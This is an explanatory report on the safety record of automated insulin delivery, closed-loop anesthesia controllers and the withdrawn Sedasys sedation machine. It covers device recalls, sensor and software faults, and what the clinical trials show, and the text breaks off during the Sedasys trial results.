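Manufacturers usually give a sensor's accuracy as an average percentage error. They compare each sensor reading with a blood measurement taken at the same moment, divide the difference by the blood value, ignoring whether the sensor read too high or too low, and average the results. The 670G's sensor had an average error of 9.64%, according to the FDA summary on Innolitics.

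A sensor that was always off by 9.6% would be fairly harmless. At a true glucose of 120 mg/dL, it would read 132 at most. But a sensor that is off by 9% on 99 readings and by 67% on the hundredth has the same average error, and that hundredth reading could put someone in the hospital.

Suppose a person's glucose is on target at 120 mg/dL, but the sensor reads 200. If one unit of insulin lowers their glucose by 50 mg/dL, the full correction is (200 − 120) / 50, or 1.6 units. That dose would lower their glucose by 80, to 40 mg/dL, which is low enough to cause confusion or a seizure. A controller that gives only 60% of the correction, as Control-IQ does, would deliver 0.96 units, and glucose would fall to about 72. The 60% rule therefore limits the harm from a bad reading as well as from stacking.

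How long the error lasts matters as much as its size. If the next few readings are correct, the controller can compensate by withholding basal insulin. For someone on 1 unit an hour, withholding it for an hour and a half would offset nearly all of the 1.6 units, though not immediately. If the sensor instead keeps reading 80 too high, it will show 152 when glucose is 72. Control-IQ would not start to cut basal insulin until its forecast fell to 112.5, by which time true glucose would be about 32, and a low-glucose alarm set at 70 would never sound.

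Some sensor errors are brief, such as those caused by a sleeper's weight pressing on the sensor. Others can last for hours or days, because acetaminophen raises the readings of some sensors and a sensor's response can drift while it is in the body. A manufacturing fault is worse, because the next sensor in the box may have it too.

### Abbott's false lows

Abbott recalled FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors for an error in the other direction, because they could read too low for an extended period. The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* warns that people might respond by eating too much or skipping insulin. An automated system connected to such a sensor would withhold insulin without waiting for the user to decide. The published totals don't separate people on automated delivery from people who dosed by hand, so they can't show whether automation made the fault more or less dangerous.

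Abbott traced the defect to one production line, which affected about three million sensors in the United States, according to Particle.news' *FDA Issues Early Alert on Certain FreeStyle Libre 3 Sensors*. By then, about half of them had probably been used or had expired. HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths* (2025) reported that only about 60 of the more than 700 serious injuries known at the time, and none of the seven deaths, had happened in the United States. It isn't clear whether Abbott sold more of the defective sensors in other countries or people there were more likely to report an injury.

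Abbott told users to check their glucose with a fingerstick whenever the sensor reading didn't match how they felt. The advice is sensible, but it works poorly for someone who is asleep, and people can easily have high glucose for hours without noticing.

### Leaks and false alarms

A controller records how much insulin it has ordered but cannot measure how much has reached the body. In the Omnipod 5 pods that Insulet recalled in March 2026, a small tear let insulin leak into the pod's casing. Glucose rose, the controller ordered more insulin, and some of that leaked as well. The controller would also count the leaked insulin as still active in the body, and so hold back later doses.

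The pod could not detect the leak directly. According to the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Omnipod 5 ACE Pump* (2026), enough leaked insulin could short the circuit, which would set off an alarm and stop delivery. Otherwise, the user got an alert only if glucose stayed high until the controller had reached its maximum automatic delivery. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* notice of April 2026 warns that some users would get no alert. In the second recall, the best clues were wet skin and the smell of insulin, according to the July 2026 notice of the same title.

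The makers of the 670G relied on fingerstick blood tests to catch this kind of problem. Its label advised against pump therapy for anyone unwilling to do four a day, because a test can reveal a blockage early. Newer systems have dropped most routine fingersticks, so the sensor is now the main warning of a failed pump.

Tandem's recently recalled pumps had the opposite problem and reported faults that didn't exist. According to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), some Mobi pumps falsely detected a blockage in an unblocked tube and stopped insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery. Stopping is reasonable when the tube is blocked, since insulin trapped under pressure can enter the body all at once when the blockage clears. But someone who sleeps through a false alarm gets no insulin for the rest of the night.

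The earlier Mobi fault involved the motor that makes the pump vibrate. According to the FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* notice of November 2025, the pump monitors the current through this motor, and if the current seems wrong, it reports a malfunction and shuts down. A mistaken reading could therefore stop insulin completely, even though the motor doesn't deliver it. The larger t:slim X2 had a similar fault in its speaker, which HCAM's *FDA Alert* links to 59 injuries. Designers have a reason to stop a pump that can no longer warn its user, but for a person with no long-acting insulin, the shutdown may well be more dangerous than a silent pump that still works.

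### Phone apps

Tandem's iPhone app let people view their pump's data and gave them limited control over it. Version 2.7, released in February 2024, could crash repeatedly, and the phone would restart it each time. The restarts increased Bluetooth traffic, which drained the pump's battery until the pump shut down, even though the controller and the pump had both worked as designed. The FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* reports 85,863 affected devices in the United States. Tandem's first update did not fully fix the problem, and a second followed in August.

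The Omnipod 5 fault was simpler and potentially much deadlier. If a user of the Android app typed ".2" for a bolus of 0.2 units, the app dropped the decimal point and displayed 2 units. Typing ".20" could produce 20 units, a hundred times the intended dose. The user still had to confirm the displayed dose, which may be why the FDA's *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App due to a Software Error* reports only two injuries among 28,919 affected devices. Insulet released a corrected version within a month of starting the recall and then locked the old one.

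In May 2025 Insulet had to warn iPhone users about a related fault. According to an FDA database entry, the app could fail to recognize the decimal separator under some regional number settings, so that 0.1 units became 1 unit. It is discouraging that the same company made a decimal-point error twice in 18 months. Both faults affected doses that users had requested, so limits on automatic dosing would not have helped.

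Users also make dosing mistakes when the software works correctly. They take boluses late, enter carbohydrates they haven't eaten, or take too much insulin for a meal. These mistakes probably cause more episodes of low blood sugar than app faults do, but they rarely lead to a recall.

### When the controller was wrong

Tandem has recalled its Control-IQ+ software twice for errors in the controller itself. The first recall, in February 2025, involved the way the controller fills gaps in sensor data by estimating the missing values from the readings around them. If glucose was above 255 mg/dL at the start or end of a gap, the software got the trend wrong and could give too much or too little insulin. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) lists 85 Mobi pumps. Tandem told their owners to turn off Control-IQ+ immediately and use the programmed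 basal rate.

The FDA ranked the second error as less severe, but it was far more widespread. When used with a Dexcom G7 sensor, pumps running some software versions could give an unexpected automatic correction dose and cause low blood sugar. Tandem began a recall in August 2025 that covered 122,958 units, according to RegDataLab (2025), which republishes FDA enforcement reports.

Both errors occurred when the controller was working with another company's sensor or dealing with a lost connection, not when it was responding normally to a good reading. This is roughly what one would expect, because developers can simulate the ordinary case millions of times but have to think of an unusual case before they can simulate it.

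### Recorded commands

In May 2018 an outside researcher reported a security weakness in the remote control for Medtronic's older Paradigm pumps. Health Canada's *Paradigm Insulin Infusion pumps Remote programmer* explains that someone near the user could record the radio signal while the user gave a bolus and replay it later to make the pump deliver another. Modern systems can block this by making each command valid only once.

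Medtronic warned customers that August and explained how to turn off remote boluses. According to its own *URGENT MEDICAL DEVICE RECALL*, it at first told only people whose pumps were under warranty. But older pumps were the ones most likely to be affected. Medtronic could not adequately fix the pumps with a software update, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA warns about potential cybersecurity concerns with certain Medtronic insulin pumps*. The weak security of these older pumps had also let the first Loop users control them from a phone.

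An FDA official told 24x7 Magazine in 2019 that the agency knew of no patient harmed through the weakness. A later case shows how hard such harm would be to detect. In December 2019 a Paradigm user with low glucose complained that the pump had recorded insulin the user had not programmed. Medtronic's cybersecurity team checked data uploaded from the pump, found nothing and closed the case without identifying a cause. The company did not check the history stored in the pump itself until after an FDA inspection, when it found entries similar in size to those in the complaint. These entries fall far short of proving an attack, but the first investigation could not have ruled one out.

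### Three years of broken rings

The same inspection led to the FDA's *Medtronic, Inc* (2021), a warning letter mostly about a plastic ring that locks the insulin cartridge into 600-series pumps, including the 670G. If the ring breaks, the pump may fail to deliver insulin. If the user then pushes the cartridge back in while connected to the tubing, they can receive a large dose at once.

Medtronic began investigating a rise in broken rings in June 2016, three months before the FDA approved the 670G. The company rated serious harm as "improbable," decided not to write to customers, and did not start a recall until November 2019. By then it had received more than 74,000 complaints about the ring. In the recall, it still told people to keep using the pump if the ring looked intact. It agreed to replace every pump with the old ring in October 2021. The FDA's *Medtronic Recalls MiniMed Insulin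 Pumps for Incorrect Insulin Dosing* lists 463,464 pumps recalled in the United States.

The FDA objected that Medtronic had divided by too large a number when estimating the chance of harm. The company's revised formula in 2021 used all the pumps it had shipped, including those still with distributors. If only half the shipped pumps are in use, this makes the risk look half as large as it is. Medtronic changed its risk categories at the same time, so the rating stayed low. It justified the new categories with death rates, although severe low blood sugar and ketoacidosis are serious harms even when the patient survives.

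Medtronic received 887 complaints about the redesigned ring by May 2021 and closed 772 of them by citing its investigation of the old ring.

The letter is fair to blame Medtronic, but the company had sent the FDA more than 57,000 of the complaints before the recall, about 45 a day for almost three and a half years. The reporting system had detected the fault, but neither the company nor the agency acted on it in time.

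### Reports without a denominator

Those reports went into MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), the FDA's public database. Manufacturers, importers and healthcare facilities must report certain deaths, injuries and malfunctions, while patients and clinicians may report voluntarily. MedDeviceGuide counted 14.4 million reports from 2020 through 2025, more than half of them about glucose monitors and insulin pumps. It attributes this mainly to a few manufacturers that file large numbers of reports.

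Consumer Reports found almost 400 deaths and 66,000 injuries linked to common diabetes devices between January 2019 and July 2020. A link doesn't establish that a device caused the harm. Someone may die while wearing a pump that worked perfectly, and a company may have to file a report before anyone knows the cause. The FDA cautions that the injuries and deaths among users of 600-series pumps may not have been caused by the broken ring. The cause of the one overdose that prompted the agency's 2019 warning about home-built systems was also not established.

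The other weakness is that the database doesn't record how many people use each device. The 1,248 serious injuries from Mobi's false alarms would be 2.5% of 50,000 users but only 0.6% of 200,000. Companies treat sales figures as confidential, and as the ring showed, the number of pumps shipped isn't the number in use. *Characterizing Complications of Deep Brain Stimulation Devices*, which uses the database to study a brain implant, notes that the FDA advises against using these data to calculate how often a problem occurs.

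The number of reported cases also depends on publicity. When Insulet announced the leaking pods in March 2026, it knew of 18 serious cases, according to Fierce Biotech's *Insulet recalls certain Omnipod 5 pumps over insulin leak risks*. Five weeks later the total was 476. Insulet had added more lots to the recall by then, but many users had probably blamed their high glucose on something else until they got the recall letter.

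In *Themes, Rates, and Risk of Adverse Events of the Artificial Pancreas*, Ferguson and Lin (2024) tried to calculate rates anyway. They searched the database by device name for reports from 2016 to 2023 and, after removing duplicates, had 97 for Medtronic's 670G and 770G, three for Insulet's Omnipod 5 and one for Tandem's t:slim X2. They estimated each company's sales and assumed that people report only one event in 100. This gave about 2,770 events per 100,000 devices for Medtronic, 300 for Insulet and 50 for Tandem.

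These rates are not usable. Medtronic alone had filed more than 57,000 reports about the ring in 600-series pumps, so a search that found 97 must have missed nearly all the reports. The paper's finding that broken casings and pumps were a leading complaint is more credible, because it doesn't need a denominator and fits the recalls. The database is good for discovering that a kind of fault exists. Even a simple count can mislead. ACP's *Insulin pumps recalled due to incorrect dosing* (2020) gives the FDA's figure of 26,421 complaints about the ring, about a third of the total in the later warning letter.

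### Did severe lows and ketoacidosis become rarer?

Trials and patient registries follow a known number of patients, so they can be used to estimate rates. They suggest that severe low blood sugar has probably not become more common with automation and may have become somewhat rarer, while ketoacidosis may have become more common.

In six pediatric trials with 519 participants, Steiman de Visser and colleagues found seven cases of ketoacidosis with automated delivery and one without. They calculated a rate 2.24 times as high with automation (95% confidence interval 1.13 to 4.42). That interval looks too narrow for eight events, because a simple calculation from seven cases against one gives a range from below 1, meaning no increase, to above 20. The trials alone don't establish whether automation raises the risk, but the registry study by Karges and colleagues, which covered far more young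 people, also found a higher risk of ketoacidosis with hybrid systems.

*Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, a 2026 review, reports that investigators consistently attributed ketoacidosis to failed infusion sets or to people not using the device as instructed. The only case in *Closed-loop insulin delivery in suboptimally controlled type 1 diabetes*, a 12-week trial with 46 people on the closed loop, also came from a failed set. The controller's calculations are therefore probably not the direct cause of ketoacidosis.

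The most favorable evidence comes from Graham, Mueller and colleagues (2024). *Real-World Use of Control-IQ Technology Is Associated with a Lower Rate* followed people aged six and over as they started using Control-IQ. Severe low blood sugar and ketoacidosis were both less common than in historical data. But the study had no control group, some of its authors worked for Tandem, and diabetes care had improved in other ways since the historical data were collected.

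Automation could still contribute to ketoacidosis indirectly. When an infusion set is partly blocked, the controller raises delivery to compensate, so glucose may climb more slowly and the user may notice later. These systems are largely meant to free users from watching their glucose closely, and users who have stopped doing so may also take longer to suspect a problem with the tubing.

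## Does automatic control of anesthesia match an anesthesiologist?

In randomized trials, automatic controllers have generally kept patients closer to the intended depth of anesthesia than anesthesiologists did when adjusting the drugs by hand. Patients under automatic control wake a minute or two sooner on average, but nobody has convincingly shown that they recover better or live longer. The form of automatic control in routine use only holds the concentration of anesthetic gas in the patient's breath at a level the anesthesiologist chooses.

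### From brain waves to a dose

General anesthesia combines unconsciousness, pain relief and muscle relaxation. When all the drugs go into a vein, propofol usually keeps the patient unconscious, remifentanil (a short-acting opioid) dampens the response to pain, and rocuronium relaxes the muscles. Most experimental closed-loop systems control only the propofol.

The controller gets its bispectral index (BIS) readings from a sensor on the forehead. A fully awake person scores near 100, and anesthesiologists usually aim for 40 to 60 during surgery. When the score differs from the target, typically 50, the controller adjusts the propofol infusion rate.

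One of the best-studied controllers is the closed-loop anesthesia delivery system (CLADS). According to Hemmerling, Taddei and colleagues (2011) in *Robotic Anesthesia*, it sets the infusion rate based on how far BIS is from 50 and how long the infusion has been running. It also allows for the time the monitor takes to average its readings and the delay before a new infusion rate takes full effect.

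### Calculating a concentration without measuring it

Many other controllers work through target-controlled infusion, in which the anesthesiologist enters details such as the patient's age and weight and chooses a target drug concentration. The pump then calculates the infusion rate using a mathematical model of how the body distributes and removes the drug. No sensor measures the propofol level in the blood, so target-controlled infusion alone is not a closed loop.

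A second model links concentration to effect. Neckebroek, Ionescu and colleagues (2018), in *A comparison of propofol-to-BIS post-operative intensive care sedation*, use this one:

$$\text{BIS} = E_0 - E_{\max}\,\frac{C_e^{\gamma}}{C_e^{\gamma} + C_{50}^{\gamma}}$$

$E_0$ is the score without any drug and $E_{\max}$ is the largest drop the drug can cause. Both are set at 100. $C_e$ is the estimated drug concentration in the brain, where the drug acts. $C_{50}$ is the concentration that produces half the maximum effect, 2.5 micrograms per milliliter (µg/ml) in an average patient. $\gamma$ is about 3 and sets how steep the curve is.

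The curve is steep enough to leave little room for error. An average patient's BIS falls from 60 to 40 as the concentration rises from 2.2 to 2.9 µg/ml. At 2.5 µg/ml, the average patient has a BIS of 50, but a less sensitive patient with a $C_{50}$ of 3.5 would have a BIS of 73 and be too lightly anesthetized for surgery. A target-controlled pump can't detect this difference, but a closed loop measures the BIS and raises the target concentration.

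Some controllers also estimate the patient's own curve. Neckebroek and colleagues tested one that starts from the average curve and adjusts it as readings arrive, and another that keeps the average curve but repeatedly forecasts BIS and recalculates the dose, like model predictive control for insulin. In 34 patients sedated after heart surgery, both reached about the same BIS as clinicians, with a median propofol concentration of 1.8 µg/ml compared with 2.6 under clinicians' control. This was a small pilot without random assignment, so differences between the patients may explain part of the gap.

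### Surgery, noise and delay

A surgeon's incision can make BIS jump. The controller reacts only after the monitor shows the change, whereas an anesthesiologist who sees the surgeon pick up the scalpel can give more drug before the incision. Some systems therefore need the stage of the operation as an input, just as an insulin controller benefits from information about meals.

Averaging the readings reduces noise but adds delay. *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2015) describes CONCERT-CL, a Chinese system that reads BIS every five seconds and averages the readings over three minutes. If a patient's BIS jumps from 50 to 80 and stays there, the average one minute later is only 60, still within the normal range.

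When the signal becomes too poor to use, Neckebroek and colleagues' system holds the last propofol concentration and alerts the nurse. *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium* (Nagata, Matsuki and colleagues, 2023) describes a Japanese system, AsisTIVA, that gradually raises the concentration instead. AsisTIVA also always keeps the target at or above 1.4 µg/ml, or 1.0 µg/ml in patients aged 80 or over.

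Insulin controllers mostly do the opposite and give less drug when the right dose is uncertain. The difference makes sense because, with a breathing machine running and an anesthesiologist in the room, somewhat too much propofol is usually manageable, but too little could let a paralyzed patient wake up during surgery. However, one AsisTIVA patient spent much of the operation too deeply anesthetized, with a BIS below 35, because the controller could not reduce the propofol below its minimum.

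Upper limits are just as hard to set. Neckebroek and colleagues capped the concentration at 15 µg/ml. By their formula, that concentration would lower an average patient's BIS almost to zero, so the cap could stop only a gross error. A Belgian team set the cap at 3 µg/ml, and anesthesiologists had to override it in nine of 45 patients to keep BIS in range.

### The propofol trials

After a first comparison in 40 patients in 2007, researchers tested CLADS at six sites in India. *A Multicenter Evaluation of a Closed-Loop Anesthesia Delivery System* randomly assigned 242 adults to the controller or to an anesthesiologist who adjusted propofol by hand, with a BIS target of 50 in both groups. Liu and colleagues compared CONCERT-CL with manual adjustment of a target-controlled pump in 180 adults at three Chinese hospitals. *Clinical evaluation of bispectral index-guided closed-loop infusion of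 propofol for preschool children* (Hua, Du and colleagues, 2024) later tested the same system in 120 children aged one to six at three hospitals.

| Trial | Time with BIS at 40–60, automatic | Time with BIS at 40–60, manual |
|---|---|---|
| *A Multicenter Evaluation of a Closed-Loop Anesthesia Delivery System* (2016) | 81% | 55% |
| CONCERT-CL, adults | 84% | 80% |
| CONCERT-CL, preschool children | 80% | 74% |

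The automatic results are within four percentage points of each other, while the manual results differ by 25. The machine's advantage therefore seems to depend mainly on the anesthesiologists it is compared with. Within the Indian trial, too, manual results varied significantly between sites, but the controller's did not.

The adult CONCERT-CL trial was probably the harder test for the machine, because it used only experienced anesthesiologists and gave them target-controlled pumps. The controller's lead of four percentage points amounts to about eight minutes in an operation of more than three hours. The researchers registered the trial only after it had finished, so outsiders can't check whether they changed the main outcome during the trial.

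The controller also adjusted the propofol target far more often than the anesthesiologists did, about 32 times an hour versus seven in adults, and 21 versus five in children. An anesthesiologist could hardly make changes that often for three hours while doing the rest of the job.

A meta-analysis published in April 2026 pooled 17 trials with 1,898 patients. *Summary of "Closed-loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia"* (Eichhorn, 2026) reports that automatic control increased the time within 10 points of the BIS target by 17.6%. Medical Dialogues' *Would You Trust a Computer to Deliver Your Anesthesia?* equates this to about 20 extra minutes in a two-hour operation.

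Nearly all of the gain came from less time below 40, where anesthesia is deeper than intended. Time above 60 did not change. Anesthesiologists working by hand evidently tend to give too much drug, which is understandable because it would be so bad for a patient to wake. In the preschool trial, by contrast, the controller did not change the time spent too deep but cut the time spent too light from about 10% to 5%.

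### Adding pain relief and muscle relaxation

BIS measures sedation, not pain, but a painful stimulus can raise it. Ngai Liu's group in France used this to control two drugs with one signal. If BIS is slightly off target, their controller adjusts only the remifentanil, on the assumption that pain caused the change. If BIS is far off, it adjusts the propofol as well. The controller was tested in a trial of 196 patients, according to Becker's ASC's *Closed Loop System Improves Adjustment of Anesthesia Levels*. It held BIS better than manual adjustment did, according to HealthDay's *Automated Propofol and Remifentanil Delivery Effective*.

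McSleepy, which Hemmerling's group built at McGill University in Canada, controls all three kinds of drug. It estimates pain from heart rate and blood pressure, using a score from −9 (too much pain relief) to 9 (too little). The anesthesiologist presses buttons to signal that the incision is coming and, later, that 20 minutes of surgery remain. After the second signal, McSleepy gives no more muscle relaxant.

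Once the patient is asleep, McSleepy waits before giving the muscle relaxant. If the anesthesiologist has trouble getting air in through the mask, they can press another button to withhold the relaxant, because a paralyzed patient whom nobody can ventilate will suffocate. The anesthesiologist can override McSleepy at any time, although it queries overrides that break its safety rules. In preliminary results from its developers, McSleepy controlled sedation and pain relief better in 30 patients than anesthesiologists did in 30 others.

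The evidence for AsisTIVA is stronger. Nagata and colleagues randomly assigned 120 patients at five Japanese hospitals to AsisTIVA or manual control. Sedation, pain relief and muscle relaxation were all adequate at once for 87% of the operation with AsisTIVA and 65% with manual control. Pain relief was adequate almost all the time in both groups, so the gain came from sedation and muscle relaxation. The researchers set out to show only that the machine was not inferior, partly to avoid making anesthesiologists anxious about losing their jobs.

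AsisTIVA has no pain sensor, so it estimates how much each increase in remifentanil reduces the propofol the patient needs, and aims for the point where more remifentanil would make little further difference. Muscle relaxation was harder to control because the surgeon's movements and the electric scalpel disturbed the monitor. *The Development of an Automated Fluid Infusion Management System to Prevent Hypotension*, a trial published in December 2025, used AsisTIVA to give the anesthesia while testing an automated fluid system, which suggests that at least some Japanese hospitals now treat AsisTIVA as a working tool.

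Other groups are trying to measure pain more directly. In *Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration*, Hureau, Caillau and colleagues (2025) tested a loop that adjusts remifentanil according to a commercial index of the body's response to pain. They tested it in 52 adults having burn surgery.

Engineers designed the controllers in these trials by hand. Controllers that learn their own dosing policy are supported by much less evidence from human studies. *Artificial Intelligence in Perioperative Planning and Management of Liver Resection* (Gairola, Solanki and colleagues, 2024) describes a study by Moore and colleagues in which a reinforcement-learning controller gave propofol to healthy volunteers more accurately and stably than a conventional technique. Anesthesia is much easier to control in volunteers who are not having surgery, because they are not reacting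 to incisions.

### Do patients do better?

Patients care about how they feel after anesthesia and whether they survive, rather than how near a controller holds BIS to 50. The most consistent benefit for them is a slightly faster recovery. In the 2026 meta-analysis, patients on automatic control had the breathing tube removed 1.7 minutes sooner. *Performance of closed-loop systems for intravenous drug administration*, by Spataru, Eiben and Pluddemann, pooled trials up to November 2022 and found that recovery after propofol was 1.3 minutes shorter with automatic control. It rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low for most outcomes, according to the abstract on IVTeam. Neither CONCERT-CL trial found a difference in how soon the tube was removed.

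Steadier blood pressure would matter more, since low pressure can injure organs. *Hemodynamic stability of closed loop anesthesia systems* pooled 20 studies and found that blood pressure was in range 88% of the time with automatic control and 85% without it. The gain is small, and the studies defined their outcomes in very different ways. The 2026 meta-analysis found no difference in the use of drugs to raise blood pressure.

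Researchers have had higher hopes that automatic control would protect the brain. Many older patients have trouble with memory and concentration after surgery. In *Early post-operative cognitive dysfunction after closed-loop versus manual target controlled-infusion*, Besch, Vettoretti and colleagues (2018) cite a rate of 26% in the first week among people aged 60 or over. Some studies, but not all, have linked lighter or more carefully monitored anesthesia to fewer such problems. If deep anesthesia contributes to them, a controller that prevents it should make them less common.

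Joosten, Rinehart and colleagues, the team that capped propofol at 3 µg/ml, tested this in 90 Belgian patients aged 60 or over in *Anesthetic Management Using Multiple Closed-loop Systems and Delayed Neurocognitive Recovery* (2020). In half the patients, three separate controllers ran at once. One adjusted propofol and remifentanil, one gave fluid in doses of 100 ml to improve the heart's output, and one set the ventilator to keep carbon dioxide in a normal range.

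A week after surgery, the median score on a 30-point cognitive test had fallen by one point in the manual group and not at all in the automated group. The difference was statistically significant, and the team concluded that automation might help recovery. But the groups had started with slightly different scores, and adjusting for this reduced the benefit to 0.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 points worse to 1.6 points better. A set of more specific cognitive tests showed no difference between the groups.

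Even if the benefit is real, the anesthesia controller may not have caused it. The three controllers ran together, so the trial can't separate their effects. Three investigators who were experts in the systems managed all the automated cases, while other anesthesiologists managed the manual ones. Every patient in the automated group also had an arterial catheter connected to a cardiac output monitor, which was optional in the manual group. Patients who spent longer with a BIS below 40 tended to lose more points, but the correlation was only 0.22, so time in deep anesthesia explained about 5% of the variation.

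Besch and colleagues' study was part of a larger French trial, ELA, designed to test whether automatic control reduces deaths within a year of surgery. DecenTrialz's *One Year Mortality After Surgery and Low Bispectral Index* lists 2,044 patients and an end date of February 2015, but the team does not appear to have published a mortality result.

Trials of anesthetic depth provide indirect evidence. BALANCED, an international trial in more than 6,000 older, high-risk patients, compared lighter anesthesia (a BIS target of 50) with deeper anesthesia (a target of 35). It found no evidence that lighter anesthesia reduced deaths within a year, according to DataLookout. In another trial, reported in *Effect of electroencephalogram guided anaesthesia administration*, one-year mortality did not differ significantly between brain-wave guidance (9.6%) and usual care (10.3%).

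These trials make a large survival benefit from automatic control unlikely, although neither tested a controller. In the adult CONCERT-CL trial, average BIS was 47.6 in both groups, so the controller mainly reduced swings around that average. If moving the target by 15 points does not measurably change survival, reducing the swings probably won't either.

### How good is BIS as a target?

Besch and colleagues prohibited ketamine, a common anesthetic, in their trial because it biases the BIS reading. A controller that relies on a biased reading can still look successful, because the trials measure its performance by the same reading it controls.

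The isolated forearm technique checks for consciousness more directly. A tight cuff keeps the muscle relaxant out of one arm, so a conscious patient can squeeze a hand when asked. The controller trials instead based their main results on monitor readings. They were also far too small to measure how often patients wake during surgery, which is rare. By 2011 Ngai Liu's controller had treated more than 1,600 patients without a reported adverse event, but even that record is compatible with a true adverse event rate of up to about one in 530.

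Hemmerling and colleagues accept that BIS is imperfect but call it the best monitor available. When Hemmerling moved to North America and the first BIS monitors arrived, typical readings during surgery were in the 20s, so anesthesiologists working without BIS had been giving far more drug than necessary. The manual groups in the trials also used BIS, so its flaws affected both sides of the comparison.

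This is a good argument for using BIS, but a weaker argument for letting a machine rely on it alone. An anesthesiologist who doubts the reading can look at the patient's heart rate, blood pressure and movements, and at what the surgeon is doing. A controller that reads only BIS can check it only against the monitor's own estimate of signal quality. Nagata and colleagues therefore insist that a specialist continuously watch AsisTIVA and be ready to take over.

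### Controlling the gas instead

Many patients breathe an anesthetic gas instead of receiving propofol, and the machine can measure that gas in their breath. The gas at the end of each breath out, called end-tidal gas, comes from deep in the lungs and roughly reflects the concentration in the blood. The FDA's *Et Control* explains how GE Healthcare's End-tidal Control software uses this measurement. The anesthesiologist sets targets for exhaled oxygen and anesthetic, and the software adjusts the gas mixer and the vaporizer breath by breath to reach them.

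The loop measures the amount of drug in the patient, not its effect. The anesthesiologist decides how much the patient needs, and the software adjusts delivery to reach that amount. The software therefore has less authority than a BIS controller, which chooses the amount itself.

GE released the software in Europe in 2010, and it was available in more than 100 countries by the time the US approved it, according to Medical Design Sourcing. The FDA received the application in May 2021 and granted premarket approval on March 17, 2022, for patients aged 18 or over. GE Healthcare (2022) said it was the only manufacturer with US approval for this kind of control. The FDA had earlier approved Sedasys, a machine that gave propofol, but only for sedation.

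*End-Tidal Control Versus Manual Control of Inhalational Anesthesia Delivery* (McCabe, Dear and colleagues, 2024) compared the software with manual control in 210 adults and was funded by GE. The anesthetic was within 5% of the chosen concentration 98% of the time with the software and 46% with manual control. The software also got most of the way to the first target in 75 seconds, about half the time the anesthesiologists took.

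Comparing how precisely each held the gas concentration favored the machine, because an anesthesiologist has little reason to be that precise if the patient is doing well. The more practical benefit is that automatic control uses less anesthetic. Anesthesiologists can save gas by reducing the flow of fresh gas and letting the patient rebreathe more of the old, but they then have to keep correcting the mixture, and the software does this for them. In a randomized trial of 200 patients summarized by NICE, the UK body that assesses treatments for the health service, the software significantly reduced the amount of anesthetic used. Anesthetic gases are also greenhouse gases, so hospitals can cut both costs and emissions whether or not a steadier concentration makes patients healthier.

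The anesthesiologist still has to change the target when an incision is coming or the patient's blood pressure has dropped, because the software does not detect either. The anesthesiologist also gives the opioids and muscle relaxants, keeps the airway open, and judges whether the patient is really asleep.

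## Why did an approved sedation machine fail?

Sedasys let a gastroenterologist and a nurse sedate patients with propofol without an anesthesiologist in the room. The FDA approved it in May 2013. Its maker, the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary Ethicon Endo-Surgery, withdrew it in March 2016, when only a handful of hospitals were using it. The best-supported explanation is that hospitals had to pay for the machine while insurers got the savings. Some doctors probably also found its sedation too light.

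### The gap it was built to fill

Patients having a colonoscopy or an upper endoscopy (a camera passed down the throat) usually get a sedative but keep breathing for themselves. Traditionally, a nurse gives them midazolam and an opioid on the gastroenterologist's orders. Propofol works better and wears off faster, but slightly too much can turn sedation into general anesthesia, and the patient may stop breathing. The American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (2009) noted that propofol's US label reserves the drug for people trained in general anesthesia. American hospitals therefore usually bring in an anesthesiologist or nurse anesthetist to give it. *One year experience with computer-assisted propofol sedation for colonoscopy* (Lin, La Selva and colleagues, 2017) cites an estimate that this costs hundreds of millions of dollars a year for low-risk endoscopies alone.

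### Less by itself, more only on request

According to the FDA's safety summary, the doctor using Sedasys chose a starting infusion rate of at most 75 micrograms per kilogram per minute (µg/kg/min), or 6 milligrams a minute for an 80 kg patient. The machine gave a loading dose over three minutes and then switched to the chosen rate. The team had to wait three minutes between increases.

Sedasys monitored oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure. It also tested whether the patient was still responsive, by regularly asking them to squeeze a vibrating handset, and it limited rate increases if they responded poorly. When oxygen fell, it automatically increased the supply to the patient's nose and mouth. Its response to trouble depended on the type of alarm:

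| Problem | What Sedasys did | How propofol resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen down to 92%, or breathing becoming too slow | Paused propofol | Automatically, at a lower rate, once the problem cleared |
| Dangerously low oxygen, or no breathing | Stopped propofol | Only when a clinician restarted it |
| Abnormal heart rate or blood pressure | Sounded an alarm | Propofol continued unless a clinician stopped it |

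The machine could reduce or stop the drug by itself, but only a person could ask for more. Lin and colleagues therefore say it was not a closed loop, though some anesthesiologists call it one. It resembled the early insulin pumps that could only suspend delivery. Those pumps resumed insulin after two hours because going without it is dangerous, whereas Sedasys could wait for a clinician because a patient who gets no more propofol wakes up.

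Clinicians could also press a button to give a bolus of 0.25 mg/kg, at most once every 90 seconds. Boluses given that often would alone deliver about 167 µg/kg/min, more than twice the starting cap on the infusion. In the main trial, clinicians gave at least one bolus in 77% of colonoscopies, and boluses made up 27% of the propofol. Sedasys warned against giving a bolus to a patient who had stopped breathing or was low on oxygen, but did not prevent it. Lin and colleagues say it did, but this contradicts the FDA's description of the approved device. The strictest limits applied only to the doses the machine controlled, so a clinician could still overdose the patient.

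### A trial against the older drugs

In 2007 Ethicon randomly assigned 1,000 adults at eight US sites to Sedasys or to midazolam with an opioid. In both groups, nurses without training in general anesthesia gave the drugs under a gastroenterologist's direction. The main measure was an oxygen-loss score based on how far and for how long oxygen fell below 90%. One minute at 85% would score about 300.

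| Result | Sedasys | Older sedatives |
|---|---|---|
| Average oxygen-loss score, colonoscopy | 17.8 | 98.8 |
| Average oxygen-loss score, upper endoscopy | 38.6 | 60.2 |
| Patients sedated more deeply than intended | 12 of 496 | 5 of 504 |
| Average recovery time, colonoscopy | 2.7 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
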